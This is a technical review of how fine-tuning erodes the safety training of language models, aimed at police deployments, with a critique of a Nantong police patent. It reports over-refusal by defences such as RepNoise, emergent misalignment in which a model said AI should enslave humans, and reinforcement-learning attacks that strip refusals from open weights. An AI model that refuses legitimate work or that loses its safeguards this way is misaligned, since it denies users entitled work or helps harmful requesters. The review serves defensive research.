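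Researchers have since found the same effect with other kinds of data. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Llama 2 and Mistral complied with more harmful requests after training on school maths problems, film reviews or code. *SafeCOMM* (2025) covers models adapted for telecoms, and *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* cites similar findings for biomedicine, finance and law.

Researchers disagree about how much fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's safety. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier work to argue that 100 harmless examples can weaken it severely. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the damage from ordinary harmless data comparatively modest. They also point out that a moderation tool flags some examples in some of the supposedly harmless datasets. The choice of examples probably explains much of the disagreement, since some of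 the earlier work deliberately picked harmless examples that resembled harmful ones.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests that the loss of safety is a structural property of fine-tuning, not just a result of bad data. If so, cleaning the data won't be enough. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) describes a filter that removes the harmless examples likely to do the most damage. The filter reduced the loss of safety but, according to the paper, filtering alone cannot fully prevent it. In police work, such a filter might also remove the records of abuse and drug dealing that the force most wants the model to handle.

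### How refusals get lost

Each token of an answer depends on the ones before it, so an answer that starts with "I can't help" will most likely continue as a refusal, and one that starts with "Here is a summary" will most likely continue as a summary, whatever the subject. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* cites evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens. Police training examples nearly all start with the answer itself, so training on them makes that kind of opening more likely. If the chance of a refusal opening falls from 99% to 70%, someone who asks three times has about a 66% chance of getting at least one answer that doesn't open with a refusal.

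Refusals also seem to depend on a small part of the network. *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites research that traces safe behaviour to a few patterns in the numbers the model uses to represent text at each layer. Fine-tuning could therefore disrupt refusals while leaving the model's grammar and knowledge intact. Some repairs, including a Chinese police method, focus on the layers most involved in safety.

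Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't protect those patterns because it adjusts the weights *W* only to reduce L_police(*W*), the average loss on the police examples. If the examples contain no refusals, the model can lose a refusal without raising this loss.

Wu and colleagues found that training can also push the model towards harmful answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on Alpaca and compared two directions of change in the weights, one that improves everyday answers and one that makes harmful answers more likely. In many layers, the cosine similarity between the two directions was above 0.3, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Two random directions among billions of weights would have a similarity of almost exactly 0. The directions plausibly overlap because both kinds of training reward the model for answering directly. The overlap could be larger or smaller for police data.

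Wang and colleagues offer another explanation, which is especially relevant to police. They trained models on helpful answers to harmless requests that the models had at first tended to refuse. The models learned to stop refusing, and this carried over to harmful requests. If a force tried to fix over-refusal by training a model to summarise child-abuse chat logs, it could also make the model comply with harmful requests.

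The carry-over was strong only when the model had refused much of the training material and could not learn a superficial rule for when to answer. When such a rule was available, the effect was about ten times weaker. This suggests a police force might limit the damage by putting the same header on every request from its case system, so the model learns to answer only when it sees the header. Wang and colleagues did not test this as a defence. The header would also act as a kind of password, so the software would have to add it and stop users from typing it.

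### When narrow training has broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects far from its training data. Betley and colleagues (2025) called this emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, for example giving malicious advice or saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. Wang and colleagues cite this as evidence that the effects of fine-tuning can spread beyond the task.

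The result depended on the apparent purpose of the code. The same kind of training did not produce the broad change when the requests explained that the user needed insecure code for a security class. The misaligned model still refused many openly harmful requests, so a test that only counts refusals could miss the problem.

Nobody seems to have shown this effect with police data. It could arise, for example, if a force trained a model on old case summaries in which officers had quietly overstated the evidence. The model would learn to overstate evidence, but it is unknown whether it would also become less trustworthy in other ways.

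### The closest test to police data

Police files, like much cyber-security material, describe crimes in detail. In *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data* (2025), ElZemity, Arief and Li fine-tuned four open models on 54,928 instructions and answers from their earlier study, *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025). About 35% of the data concerns malware, and 25% concerns phishing and other ways of tricking people. The answers describe attacks step by step but contain no working code.

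The researchers tested the models with garak, an NVIDIA program that sends hostile prompts and counts harmful or inappropriate outputs as failures. They ran 14,395 tests and averaged the results of five runs. The table shows the failure rates for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The last column is for a version trained on reworded data.

| Type of test | Number of tests | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on reworded data |
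|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 5,425 | 8.6% | 63.2% | 4.5% |
| Disclosing sensitive information | 370 | 15.4% | 55.6% | 11.8% |
| Data and model poisoning | 2,170 | 11.8% | 69.5% | 11.5% |
| Improper output handling | 1,280 | 8.4% | 48.5% | 4.7% |
| Excessive agency (acting beyond its authority) | 60 | 12.8% | 61.8% | 9.3% |
| Weaknesses in embeddings | 1,180 | 20.0% | 61.9% | 6.5% |
| Misinformation | 3,910 | 14.9% | 72.9% | 19.7% |

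Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and DeepSeek R1 8B showed the same pattern. Across all four models, failure rates ranged from 7.8% to 22.8% before fine-tuning and from 48.5% to 77.5% afterwards.

These effects are large, but it is unclear how much of the damage came from the malicious content, because ElZemity and colleagues did not also fine-tune the models on an equally large harmless set. They call the study an independent validation of their earlier one because it used a different testing tool, but the same team ran both studies with the same data.

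The reworded data included warnings about misuse, statements about legal limits and an explanation of how the information helps defenders. Models trained on this version did better than the originals in every category except misinformation, where all four did slightly worse. The technical content was meant to stay the same, so the way the answers presented it may have mattered more than the subject. This fits Betley and colleagues' result for the security class.

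ElZemity and colleagues write that the reworded data preserved the models' technical usefulness, but they report no task-accuracy score for these models. The test times suggest that the models trained on reworded data may refuse many requests, perhaps including legitimate ones. Mistral took 69 minutes to finish the tests before fine-tuning, 112 after training on the original data and 65 after training on the reworded data. They attribute the models' speed before fine-tuning partly to quick refusals.

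A police force could not simply copy this method, because a witness statement cannot end with a paragraph about legal limits. The rewording also needs a model that will process the material. ElZemity and colleagues tried GPT-4o, Claude 3 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which either refused or were impractical to run on so much data. They then chose DeepSeek-R1, partly because it has fewer safeguards, and ran it locally.

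Like the cyber-security data, police data can include harmful material, such as drug recipes, grooming messages and instructions for fraud. But a police model normally has to report what someone did, whereas the cyber-security answers explain how to do it. A model that learns only to label logs as "strong" or "weak" evidence is trained even less to give harmful help. The cyber-security failure rates are therefore probably a poor guide to how a police classifier would behave, and more relevant to a model that explains criminal methods to investigators.

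No published test appears to have measured how fine-tuning on real police records affects a model's refusals. The police studies by Relins and Birks and by Hasan and colleagues measured accuracy and realism.

### Repairs during fine-tuning

The simplest repair is to add safety examples to the training data. The force then minimises

L_police(*W*) + λ · L_safety(*W*)

where L_safety is the loss on the safety examples and λ sets how much they count. With λ at 0, this is ordinary fine-tuning. A larger λ makes training correct any change that weakens the model's refusals. The safety set should also include legitimate requests with full answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse anything alarming.

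*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that including safety data limits the loss of safety during fine-tuning, and finds that the trade-off improves when this data overlaps with the task data. A police force would therefore probably gain more from safety examples about officers misusing case files than from a general set of questions about bombs.

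A force can also restrict how far training moves the model, by minimising

L_police(*W*), subject to ‖*W* − *W*₀‖ ≤ ρ

where *W*₀ is the original set of weights and ρ is the largest change allowed. If ρ is very small, the model keeps its refusals but learns little about police work. Other methods, such as SaLoRA, limit the direction of the change instead of its size. They restrict the adapter to changes that should leave safety intact.

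Safety-aware probing, which Wu and colleagues developed, changes the training steps themselves. It needs a small set of harmful requests, each with a safe and a harmful answer. Each training step works as follows:

1. Calculate a small change to the weights that would make the model more harmful: Δ*W* = ε · ∇_W [L(safe answers) − L(harmful answers)]. The symbol ∇_W means the direction in which the quantity rises fastest as the weights change, and ε keeps the change small.
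2. Check whether that change would help with the police task by calculating *G* = L_police(*W* + Δ*W*, *V*) − L_police(*W*, *V*). Here *V* is a set of numbers, initially zero, that the program adds to the outputs of some layers. If *G* is negative, becoming more harmful would make the model better at the task, so ordinary training might move it that way.
3. Adjust *V* to raise *G*, so that the harmful change becomes less attractive.
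4. Update the weights on the police examples with *V* in place.

The program discards *V* when training ends, so the finished model runs at normal speed.

Wu and colleagues compared these repairs on three models of about 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 2,000 Alpaca examples. They tested safety with 1,000 harmful prompts and used another model to judge whether each output was unsafe. They scored the everyday answers by similarity to reference answers. They also fine-tuned Llama 2 on five reading, reasoning and classification tasks that have right and wrong answers.

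| Method | Unsafe outputs, Alpaca (three models) | Similarity to reference answers | Unsafe outputs, five tasks (Llama 2) | Accuracy, five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.5% | 0.456 | 30.9% | 60.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.4% | 0.516 | 31.6% | 69.3% |
| Added safety examples (SafeInstr) | 26.2% | 0.511 | 29.2% | 67.4% |
| Restricted updates (SaLoRA) | 30.6% | 0.503 | 28.9% | 67.8% |
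| Safety-aware probing | 23.1% | 0.519 | 24.9% | 70.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safety far less here than fine-tuning on cyber-security data did in ElZemity and colleagues' tests. It raised the rate of unsafe outputs by about five percentage points on Alpaca and by less than one on the five tasks. The effect also varied with the subject. For Llama 2, unsafe outputs rose from 30.9% to 35.4% after training on summaries of chat conversations, but fell to 27.3% after training on medical conversations. With 1,000 test prompts, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

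Adding safety examples reduced unsafe outputs on Alpaca by 11 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, with almost no loss in answer quality. On the five tasks, it reduced unsafe outputs much less and lowered accuracy by about two points. Safety-aware probing was safer and slightly better at the tasks. On the chat summaries, probably the closest of these tasks to police work, it cut unsafe outputs from 35.4% to 21.7% with almost no change in similarity to the reference summaries.

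The main drawback of safety-aware probing is that training takes about 2.5 times as long, which is acceptable for a small adapter. It needs hardly any extra memory. But Wu and colleagues were testing their own method, and they did not measure refusals of legitimate requests. Even in their best average result, nearly a quarter of the harmful prompts produced unsafe outputs, so a force would still need permissions and a separate checker. Combining repairs can also help. With poisoned training data, adding probing to safety examples cut unsafe outputs from an average of 30.6% to 25.3%.

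### Resisting reinforcement learning

These repairs depend on the trainer wanting to keep the model safe. An officer or a thief with a copy of the weights may want to remove its safety training. *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who use reinforcement learning, the method behind RLHF. The attacker's program scores several of the model's answers to each request and rewards the most harmful ones, just as a police force could reward summaries that include every date in a file.

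Reinforcement learning removed refusals with less damage to the model than supervised fine-tuning did. Before any attack, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters gave unsafe answers to 7.75% of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench and answered 89.4% of a set of maths problems correctly. Supervised fine-tuning at a common setting raised unsafe answers to 38.25% but cut maths accuracy to 33.2%. Reinforcement learning raised unsafe answers to 45% and left maths accuracy at 89.2%. A police force that checked only how well its model did the job could miss that someone had removed its refusals.

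Token Buncher is a defence that the model's owner applies before anyone can attack it. It relies on the fact that reinforcement learning needs variety. If the model writes four identical answers, they all get the same score, so there is nothing to learn from the comparison. Feng and colleagues measure variety by entropy, which for the next token is

H = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

summed over every possible token *v*. If two tokens are equally likely, H is about 0.69. If one has a 99% chance and the other 1%, H is only about 0.06.

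Token Buncher itself uses reinforcement learning. For harmful requests, the reward is −H, averaged over the answer, so the model learns to give nearly the same safe answer every time. For ordinary requests, the reward falls as the model's probabilities move away from the original ones, which protects its normal behaviour. Token Buncher also adds random noise to the probabilities of unlikely tokens after harmful requests. An attack that makes those tokens more likely also amplifies the noise, so the model starts to produce gibberish.

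Feng and colleagues attacked three protected models with four types of reinforcement learning. Unsafe answers never exceeded 2% on HarmBench or on a second set of dangerous requests. After the attack that had raised Qwen's rate to 45%, the protected model gave unsafe answers 0.75% of the time. The defence was weaker when the attacker's training requests differed greatly from those used to build it, and about 14% of answers were then unsafe. The defence had little effect on ordinary ability, changing scores on two maths tests and one general-knowledge test by between −2.6 and +2.4 percentage points.

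A police force could benefit from choosing an open model that already has this protection. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a protected model on harmless arithmetic and maths tasks, and it learned about as well as the original and still resisted attack afterwards. But those tasks are nothing like summarising abuse logs. The defence is designed to make the model hard to retrain on requests that resemble harmful ones, so it might also stop a force from training the model to do that work. The results do not show whether it would, or how much safety a force would lose through its own harmless reinforcement learning without the defence.

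### Why one safety score misleads

Suppose a police force trains three versions of a model with different weights λ on the safety examples. It tests each on 1,000 legitimate requests, 300 of which concern abuse, drugs or violence, and on 100 requests that the model must refuse. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Version | Legitimate requests refused | Accuracy of the answers it gives | Correct answers to legitimate requests | Forbidden requests it helps with |
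|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no safety examples | 10 (1%) | 90% | 891 | 40 of 100 |
| B, moderate λ | 40 (4%) | 88% | 845 | 10 of 100 |
| C, high λ | 300 (30%) | 88% | 616 | 2 of 100 |

C is the safest on forbidden requests, but it gives 229 fewer correct answers than B. If 240 of its 300 refusals are of the requests about abuse, drugs or violence, it refuses 80% of those requests, and the child-protection team will probably stop using it. Judging by accuracy alone would be just as bad as judging by forbidden requests alone, because the force would then choose A, which helps with 40% of forbidden requests.

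The choice also depends on how often people make forbidden requests. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is forbidden. Over 100,000 requests, moving from A to B prevents 30 harmful answers and causes about 3,000 more refusals of legitimate work, or 100 for each harmful answer prevented. Moving from B to C prevents 8 more harmful answers and causes about 26,000 more refusals, or roughly 3,250 for each one. Moving to C might be justified if every harmful answer exposed an informant, but it would be hard to justify if most of them explained how to pick a lock.

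The same problem occurs in real models. Feng and colleagues tested several defences on XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that sound dangerous. These results are for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 without any attack. RepNoise and SEAM are earlier defences against harmful fine-tuning.

| Defence | Maths accuracy | Complied with unsafe requests | Did not comply with safe requests |
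|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 30.0% | 1.6% |
| RepNoise | 77.0% | 0.0% | 55.6% |
| SEAM | 36.4% | 8.0% | 40.4% |
| Token Buncher | 87.6% | 9.5% | 4.0% |

Of the three defences, RepNoise had a perfect score on unsafe compliance and Token Buncher had the worst. But RepNoise refused more than half of the safe requests, while Token Buncher refused only 4%. SEAM did slightly better than Token Buncher on unsafe requests, but it refused ten times as many safe ones and solved barely a third of the maths problems. A police force that chose a model on its safety score alone could end up with one that refuses legitimate work, such as reading case files.

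## A police method that builds on safety-related layers

The police of Nantong propose building a new model from the layers that react most to safety questions before teaching it police work. Most other repairs try to protect the refusals a model already has. The method is described in *Super digital intelligent police system generation method and program product* (CN122021796A, inventor Yang Guangxue), the patent application that also calls police requirements stricter than those of other fields.

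The Nantong police reject the usual ways of making a model safe, including RLHF, DPO and safety fine-tuning. They argue that these methods need a lot of carefully labelled data, which is expensive and still can't cover every risk. They also argue that most of these methods work from outside the model's internal structure and so leave it vulnerable to new kinds of attack. They want safety to be "endogenous", meaning built into the structure from the start.

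### How the method works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 32. For every token, each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list of the same length, called its activation.

The force begins with a model that has already had general safety training. It feeds the model safety questions with answers, some of them positive (safe) examples and some negative (unsafe), and records the activation of every layer. The software then draws *K* pairs, each with one positive and one negative example, and averages their cosine similarity at each layer *l*:

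s(*l*) = (1/*K*) · Σ cos(pₖ(*l*), nₖ(*l*))

Here pₖ(*l*) and nₖ(*l*) are the layer's activations for the two examples in pair *k*. If the average is below a preset threshold, the layer counts as safety-sensitive. The claims do not specify the threshold or the number of pairs.

Suppose a model has only four layers, with average similarities of 0.97, 0.91, 0.62 and 0.70, and the threshold is 0.75. The first two layers respond to safe and unsafe examples in much the same way. Layers three and four have similarities below the threshold, so the method selects them.

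Next, the method mixes the weights of the selected layers with those of a new layer filled with random numbers. It does this twice, which gives a weight matrix *A* and an offset matrix *B*. The English translation of the application has lost its formulas, so the next two are reconstructions. They follow the definitions around the gaps and a closely matching rule that Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer as Linear Expansion of Learngene*, used to build image classifiers. If S₃ and S₄ are the weights of the selected layers and R is the random layer, the mixtures would be

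*A* = R + α₃S₃ + α₄S₄ and *B* = R + β₃S₃ + β₄S₄

where training can adjust the α and β values. Each of the two "matrices" has room for all the weights of one layer.

The force then builds a small auxiliary model with *L* layers. These layers have no weights of their own. The software computes them from *A*, *B* and the layer's position:

weights of layer *l* = *B* + ((*l* − 1)/*L*) · *A*

Distilling the original model into the auxiliary one adjusts *A* and *B*. The police force can then generate a model of any depth by replacing *L* with the new number of layers.

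For example, let *B* have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), and let *A* have the rows (4, −4) and (0, 8). A four-layer model would get these weights:

| Layer | Relative position | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 3, −1 | 1, 5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4, −2 | 1, 7 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 5, −3 | 1, 9 |

In an eight-layer model, the positions would rise in steps of 0.125. The second layer would have the rows (2.5, −0.5) and (1, 4), and the third would be the same as the second layer in the table.

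Finally, the force fine-tunes the new model on a general set of safety dialogues, and after that on police data.

### Earlier research on both ideas

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for safety-related layers in four safety-trained models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters. They put 100 ordinary and 100 malicious questions into the same template, so that the last token was always the same, and compared the activations at that token. In the first few layers, the activations for an ordinary and a malicious question differed no more than those for two ordinary questions. Somewhere in the middle layers, the ordinary-malicious pairs began to differ more than the ordinary pairs, and this gap widened quickly and then levelled off. The researchers also had versions of three of the models without safety training, and none of these showed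 a noticeable gap at any layer.

Li and colleagues considered this curve too imprecise to show where the safety layers begin and end. They therefore multiplied the weights in different ranges of layers by a number close to 1 and counted how many of 721 harmless but alarming-sounding questions the model refused. Llama 2 normally refused 169. Amplifying layers 6 to 14 by 15% raised this to 297, more than with any longer or shorter range they tried. Weakening layers 11 to 15 of Phi-3 by 20% reduced its refusals from 270 to 149.

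They then froze the safety layers, so fine-tuning could change only the rest of the model. The table shows how many of 520 malicious questions each model answered before and after fine-tuning on harmless data.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After full fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with safety layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 5.8% | 44.4% | 9.6% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 1.4% | 10.6% | 2.9% |
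| Gemma (2 billion) | 3.3% | 18.3% | 5.6% |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.8% | 40.0% | 7.1% |

The models learned the new task about as well with the layers frozen. Neither freezing other blocks of layers nor freezing individual neurons that earlier research had linked to safety protected the models. This is good evidence that refusals depend heavily on certain middle layers. But the Nantong method makes a much bigger change than Li and colleagues, who left those layers in place. It takes out the layers' weights, mixes them and spreads the mixture over a whole new model.

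The growth rule has worked for images. Xia and colleagues reduced the weights of each layer in a trained image classifier to a single number and found that these numbers lay roughly on a straight line from first layer to last. They then trained an *A* and a *B* by distillation and used the linear rule to generate 24 classifiers of different sizes. All but one beat the same classifier trained from random weights, though by at most 1.7 percentage points. The main benefit was faster training, with ten depths of the largest classifier taking 500 passes through the training images in total, compared with 1,000 from scratch.

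The benefit was larger on new tasks with less data. On a set of images in 100 categories, a six-layer classifier grown this way scored 83.6%, compared with 73.3% for one trained from scratch and 84.4% for a fully pretrained one. Xia and colleagues did not test language models or refusals.

The abstract, background and claims of the Nantong application report no experiment that would fill this gap. The abstract describes the method as having "high reliability and high safety" but gives no figure for either. A patent application can be filed without test results, but a police force that wanted to use the method would have to run the tests itself.

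### Is ordinary safety training so limited?

The complaint about cost is partly fair, because people have to write or judge the examples, but there are cheaper ways to get them. *PolicyAlign* (2026) describes a method for training a model from written safety policies in fields where good examples are scarce. In finance, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 kept its original score of 42% on a test of financial questions after this training, while conventional supervised fine-tuning cut the score to 35.3%. On a medical exam, the original model scored 58.9%, the policy-trained one 57.3% and the conventionally fine-tuned one 46.0%. The paper tested three fields and did not include policing, but police forces have many written policies.

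*AlphaAlign* (2025) also argues that teaching a model quick refusals makes for superficial safety training, and it objects to methods that need many worked examples of safety reasoning. It instead uses reinforcement learning with very little supervision, which leaves the model's structure unchanged.

The description of safety training as external is harder to defend. RLHF, DPO and safety fine-tuning all change the model's weights. Li and colleagues found safety layers only in models that had been through such training, so the "endogenous" layers used in the Nantong method come from the kind of training the Nantong paper rejects. The method also includes safety fine-tuning on the general dialogues, and it needs labelled examples to find the layers. It may need fewer of them than safety training does, since Li and colleagues got clear curves from 200 questions.

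Nothing in the method deals specifically with new attacks, and a student model that copies its teacher will probably copy the teacher's weaknesses. To test the claim, the force could leave several types of attack out of all the training data, then try them on the Nantong model and on the original model fine-tuned on the same safety dialogues. If the attacks succeeded about equally often on both, the new structure would have added no protection against them.

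### Safety or only topic?

A low similarity shows that a layer responds differently to the safe and unsafe examples, but not why. If the safe examples are about parking fines and the unsafe ones about bombs, the layer may be reacting to the subject. If the examples differ mainly in their answers, it may be reacting to the difference between "I can't help" and "Here is how".

Li and colleagues guarded against this by also comparing ordinary questions with each other. The Nantong claims include no such comparison. Omitting it could bias the selection towards late layers, because Li and colleagues found that differences in meaning between ordinary questions had their strongest effect after the safety layers.

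The method also applies the threshold to each layer's output, which includes the effects of all earlier layers. In the invented four-layer model, similarity drops from 0.91 to 0.62 at layer three, so that layer pushes safe and unsafe examples apart. Similarity rises to 0.70 at layer four, so that layer brings them slightly closer together, but the method still selects both layers.

A more direct test is to change a layer and see what happens to refusals. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* reports that weakening layer 13 of Llama 3 sharply reduced refusals and amplifying it sharply increased them. In Qwen 2.5, layer 18 was the most sensitive. Li and colleagues initially picked layers 7 to 12 for Llama 3, so the two methods roughly agree. Part of the difference may come from how each team numbers the layers. *UpSafe°C* (2025) trained a simple classifier on the activations and also found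 safety signals concentrated in a few intermediate layers.

The choice of test questions could still change which layers are selected. In *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026), some sensitive layers differed by language, and the patterns across layers differed by category of harm. Testing with questions about weapons might therefore lead to different layers than testing with questions about informants.

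A force could test whether the selected layers respond to safety or merely to subject by using pairs of questions on the same subject, such as "How do I recognise a drug laboratory?" and "How do I set up a drug laboratory?" It would also need pairs of harmless questions on different subjects, and a version of the model without safety training. If the layers respond to safety, they should separate the two drug questions much more in the safety-trained version than in the version without that training. The force should then amplify and weaken those layers, do the same to an equally large block of other layers, and count refusals of both harmful and legitimate requests. If the two blocks had similar effects, the method would not have identified layers specific to safety.

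### How much can two layers hold?

The 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 contain about 7 billion numbers. *A* and *B* would contain about 440 million, or 6% as many. The linear rule also restricts what a generated model can do. In the worked example, the number in the upper left corner has to be 2, 3, 4 and 5 in the four successive layers, and could not be 2, 5, 3 and 4 even if that worked better.

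The evidence for a straight line is weak. Xia and colleagues saw the line only after compressing about 7 million weights per layer into one number, and a trend in that number is poor evidence about individual weights. They also got slightly better results when they applied the rule only from the third layer on.

Mixing the layers is also a problem because the units inside a layer have no fixed order. The fiftieth unit in layer three may do a different job from the fiftieth in layer four, and adding their weights could produce a unit that does neither. Distillation might repair this, but the more it changes *A* and *B*, the less they may retain from the safety layers.

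Safety layers may also be a poor source of general ability. Li and colleagues moved the second half of the layers from the safety-trained Llama 3 into the version without safety training. That version then gave better answers but still didn't refuse malicious questions. Moving the safety layers and everything before them didn't improve its answers. A model built mainly from safety layers might therefore start with little of the skill needed to read a witness statement.

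Further training can correct many weaknesses in a model's starting weights. Xia and colleagues used the linear rule only to set those weights, then trained every layer freely on more than a million images. The Nantong claims do not specify whether the layers are also trained freely. Even if they are, the method trains the generated model directly on safety dialogues and police data, which are unlikely to contain enough text to teach it the general language skills that *A* and *B* failed to keep.

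*Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) describes a less restrictive way to grow a language model. Each new layer is a mixture of all the old layers, in proportions that training can adjust. To grow a model from four layers to eight, the software learns 32 proportions for each type of component.

To test whether two layers are enough, a police force could build three models of the same size. It would grow one from the safety-sensitive layers, grow another in the same way from randomly chosen layers, and copy whole layers from the original model into the third. After identical fine-tuning, it would compare the models' refusals, general language ability and scores on the police tasks that Tong and colleagues collected. If the third model scored much better on police tasks, the linear rule would have lost too much of the original model's ability. If the first two refused equally well, the force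 would have no reason to look for safety layers.

### Does police fine-tuning undo the work?

The method trains the model on police data last, after the safety dialogues. Later training can weaken refusals even when the material is harmless, and the claims include no safeguard during the police training.

The method makes the obvious remedy, freezing the safety layers, difficult. A police force can freeze the safety layers of an ordinary model and train the others, but every layer of the Nantong model begins as a mixture that includes safety layers, so there may be no separate block to freeze. The force would have to look for safety layers again after training on the safety dialogues, and might not find any.

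Freezing the safety layers also gives limited protection if the training data is harmful. When Li and colleagues added 50 harmful examples to 1,000 ordinary ones, Llama 2 answered 7.9% of malicious questions with those layers frozen, compared with 26.0% after full fine-tuning. With 200 harmful examples, the figures were 68.3% and 93.5%. Police records should weaken the model's safety less than those examples did, but a force could not assume they would have no effect.

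Distillation can also weaken safety, so a model may have lost some before it is fine-tuned on police data. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 open models against 56 ways of getting round their safety training and concluded that distillation and other later training may systematically reduce safety. In *UpSafe°C*, a search for safety layers gave less consistent results in distilled models, possibly because distillation had blurred the difference between harmful and harmless requests. *Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), the most worrying of these studies for police, found that distilled models went back to levels of criminal bias comparable to those of much smaller, less aligned models.

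These studies concern models that developers distilled for general use or for reasoning. The Nantong police distil specifically to keep safety, which might work better. *SafeGene* (2026) has the same aim but a more promising order of steps. It distils the difference between a safe model and a damaged one into a separate adapter, keeps the adapter layers that transfer best, and adds them to models that have already learned their task. A few examples are enough to adjust the adapter's strength. A police force could add such layers after its police fine-tuning, so that no later step would undo the result.

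To test the method, the force would put the same forbidden and legitimate requests to the model after each step (distillation, expansion, the safety dialogues and the police data). It would also put them to the original model, fine-tuned on the same two sets of data, and to a Nantong model that received the police data first. The method would pass if the finished model helped with fewer forbidden requests than the fine-tuned original, without refusing more legitimate ones or doing worse at police tasks.

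### No protection for confidential data

The Nantong police want to avoid leaks, among other risks, but none of the method's steps controls who can see which information. The safety dialogues might teach the model to refuse requests for a witness's address, but not to recognize which officers are entitled to it.

The final step puts police data into the model's weights, and the claims do not mention an adapter. To remove a record, the force would have to go back to the model as it was before that step and repeat the step without that record.

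The method could help indirectly by letting a police force generate a model small enough to run on its own computers. But small open models can already be downloaded.

A force could check for any further benefit by planting invented names and phone numbers in the police data, once in some records and ten times in others. It would train the Nantong model and an ordinary model of the same size on this data, give each the words that come before a planted number, and count how often it completes the number correctly. Testing the models on invented numbers left out of the training data would show how often they guess correctly by chance. The two models would also need similar accuracy on police tasks, because a model that learned little from the records would also leak little.
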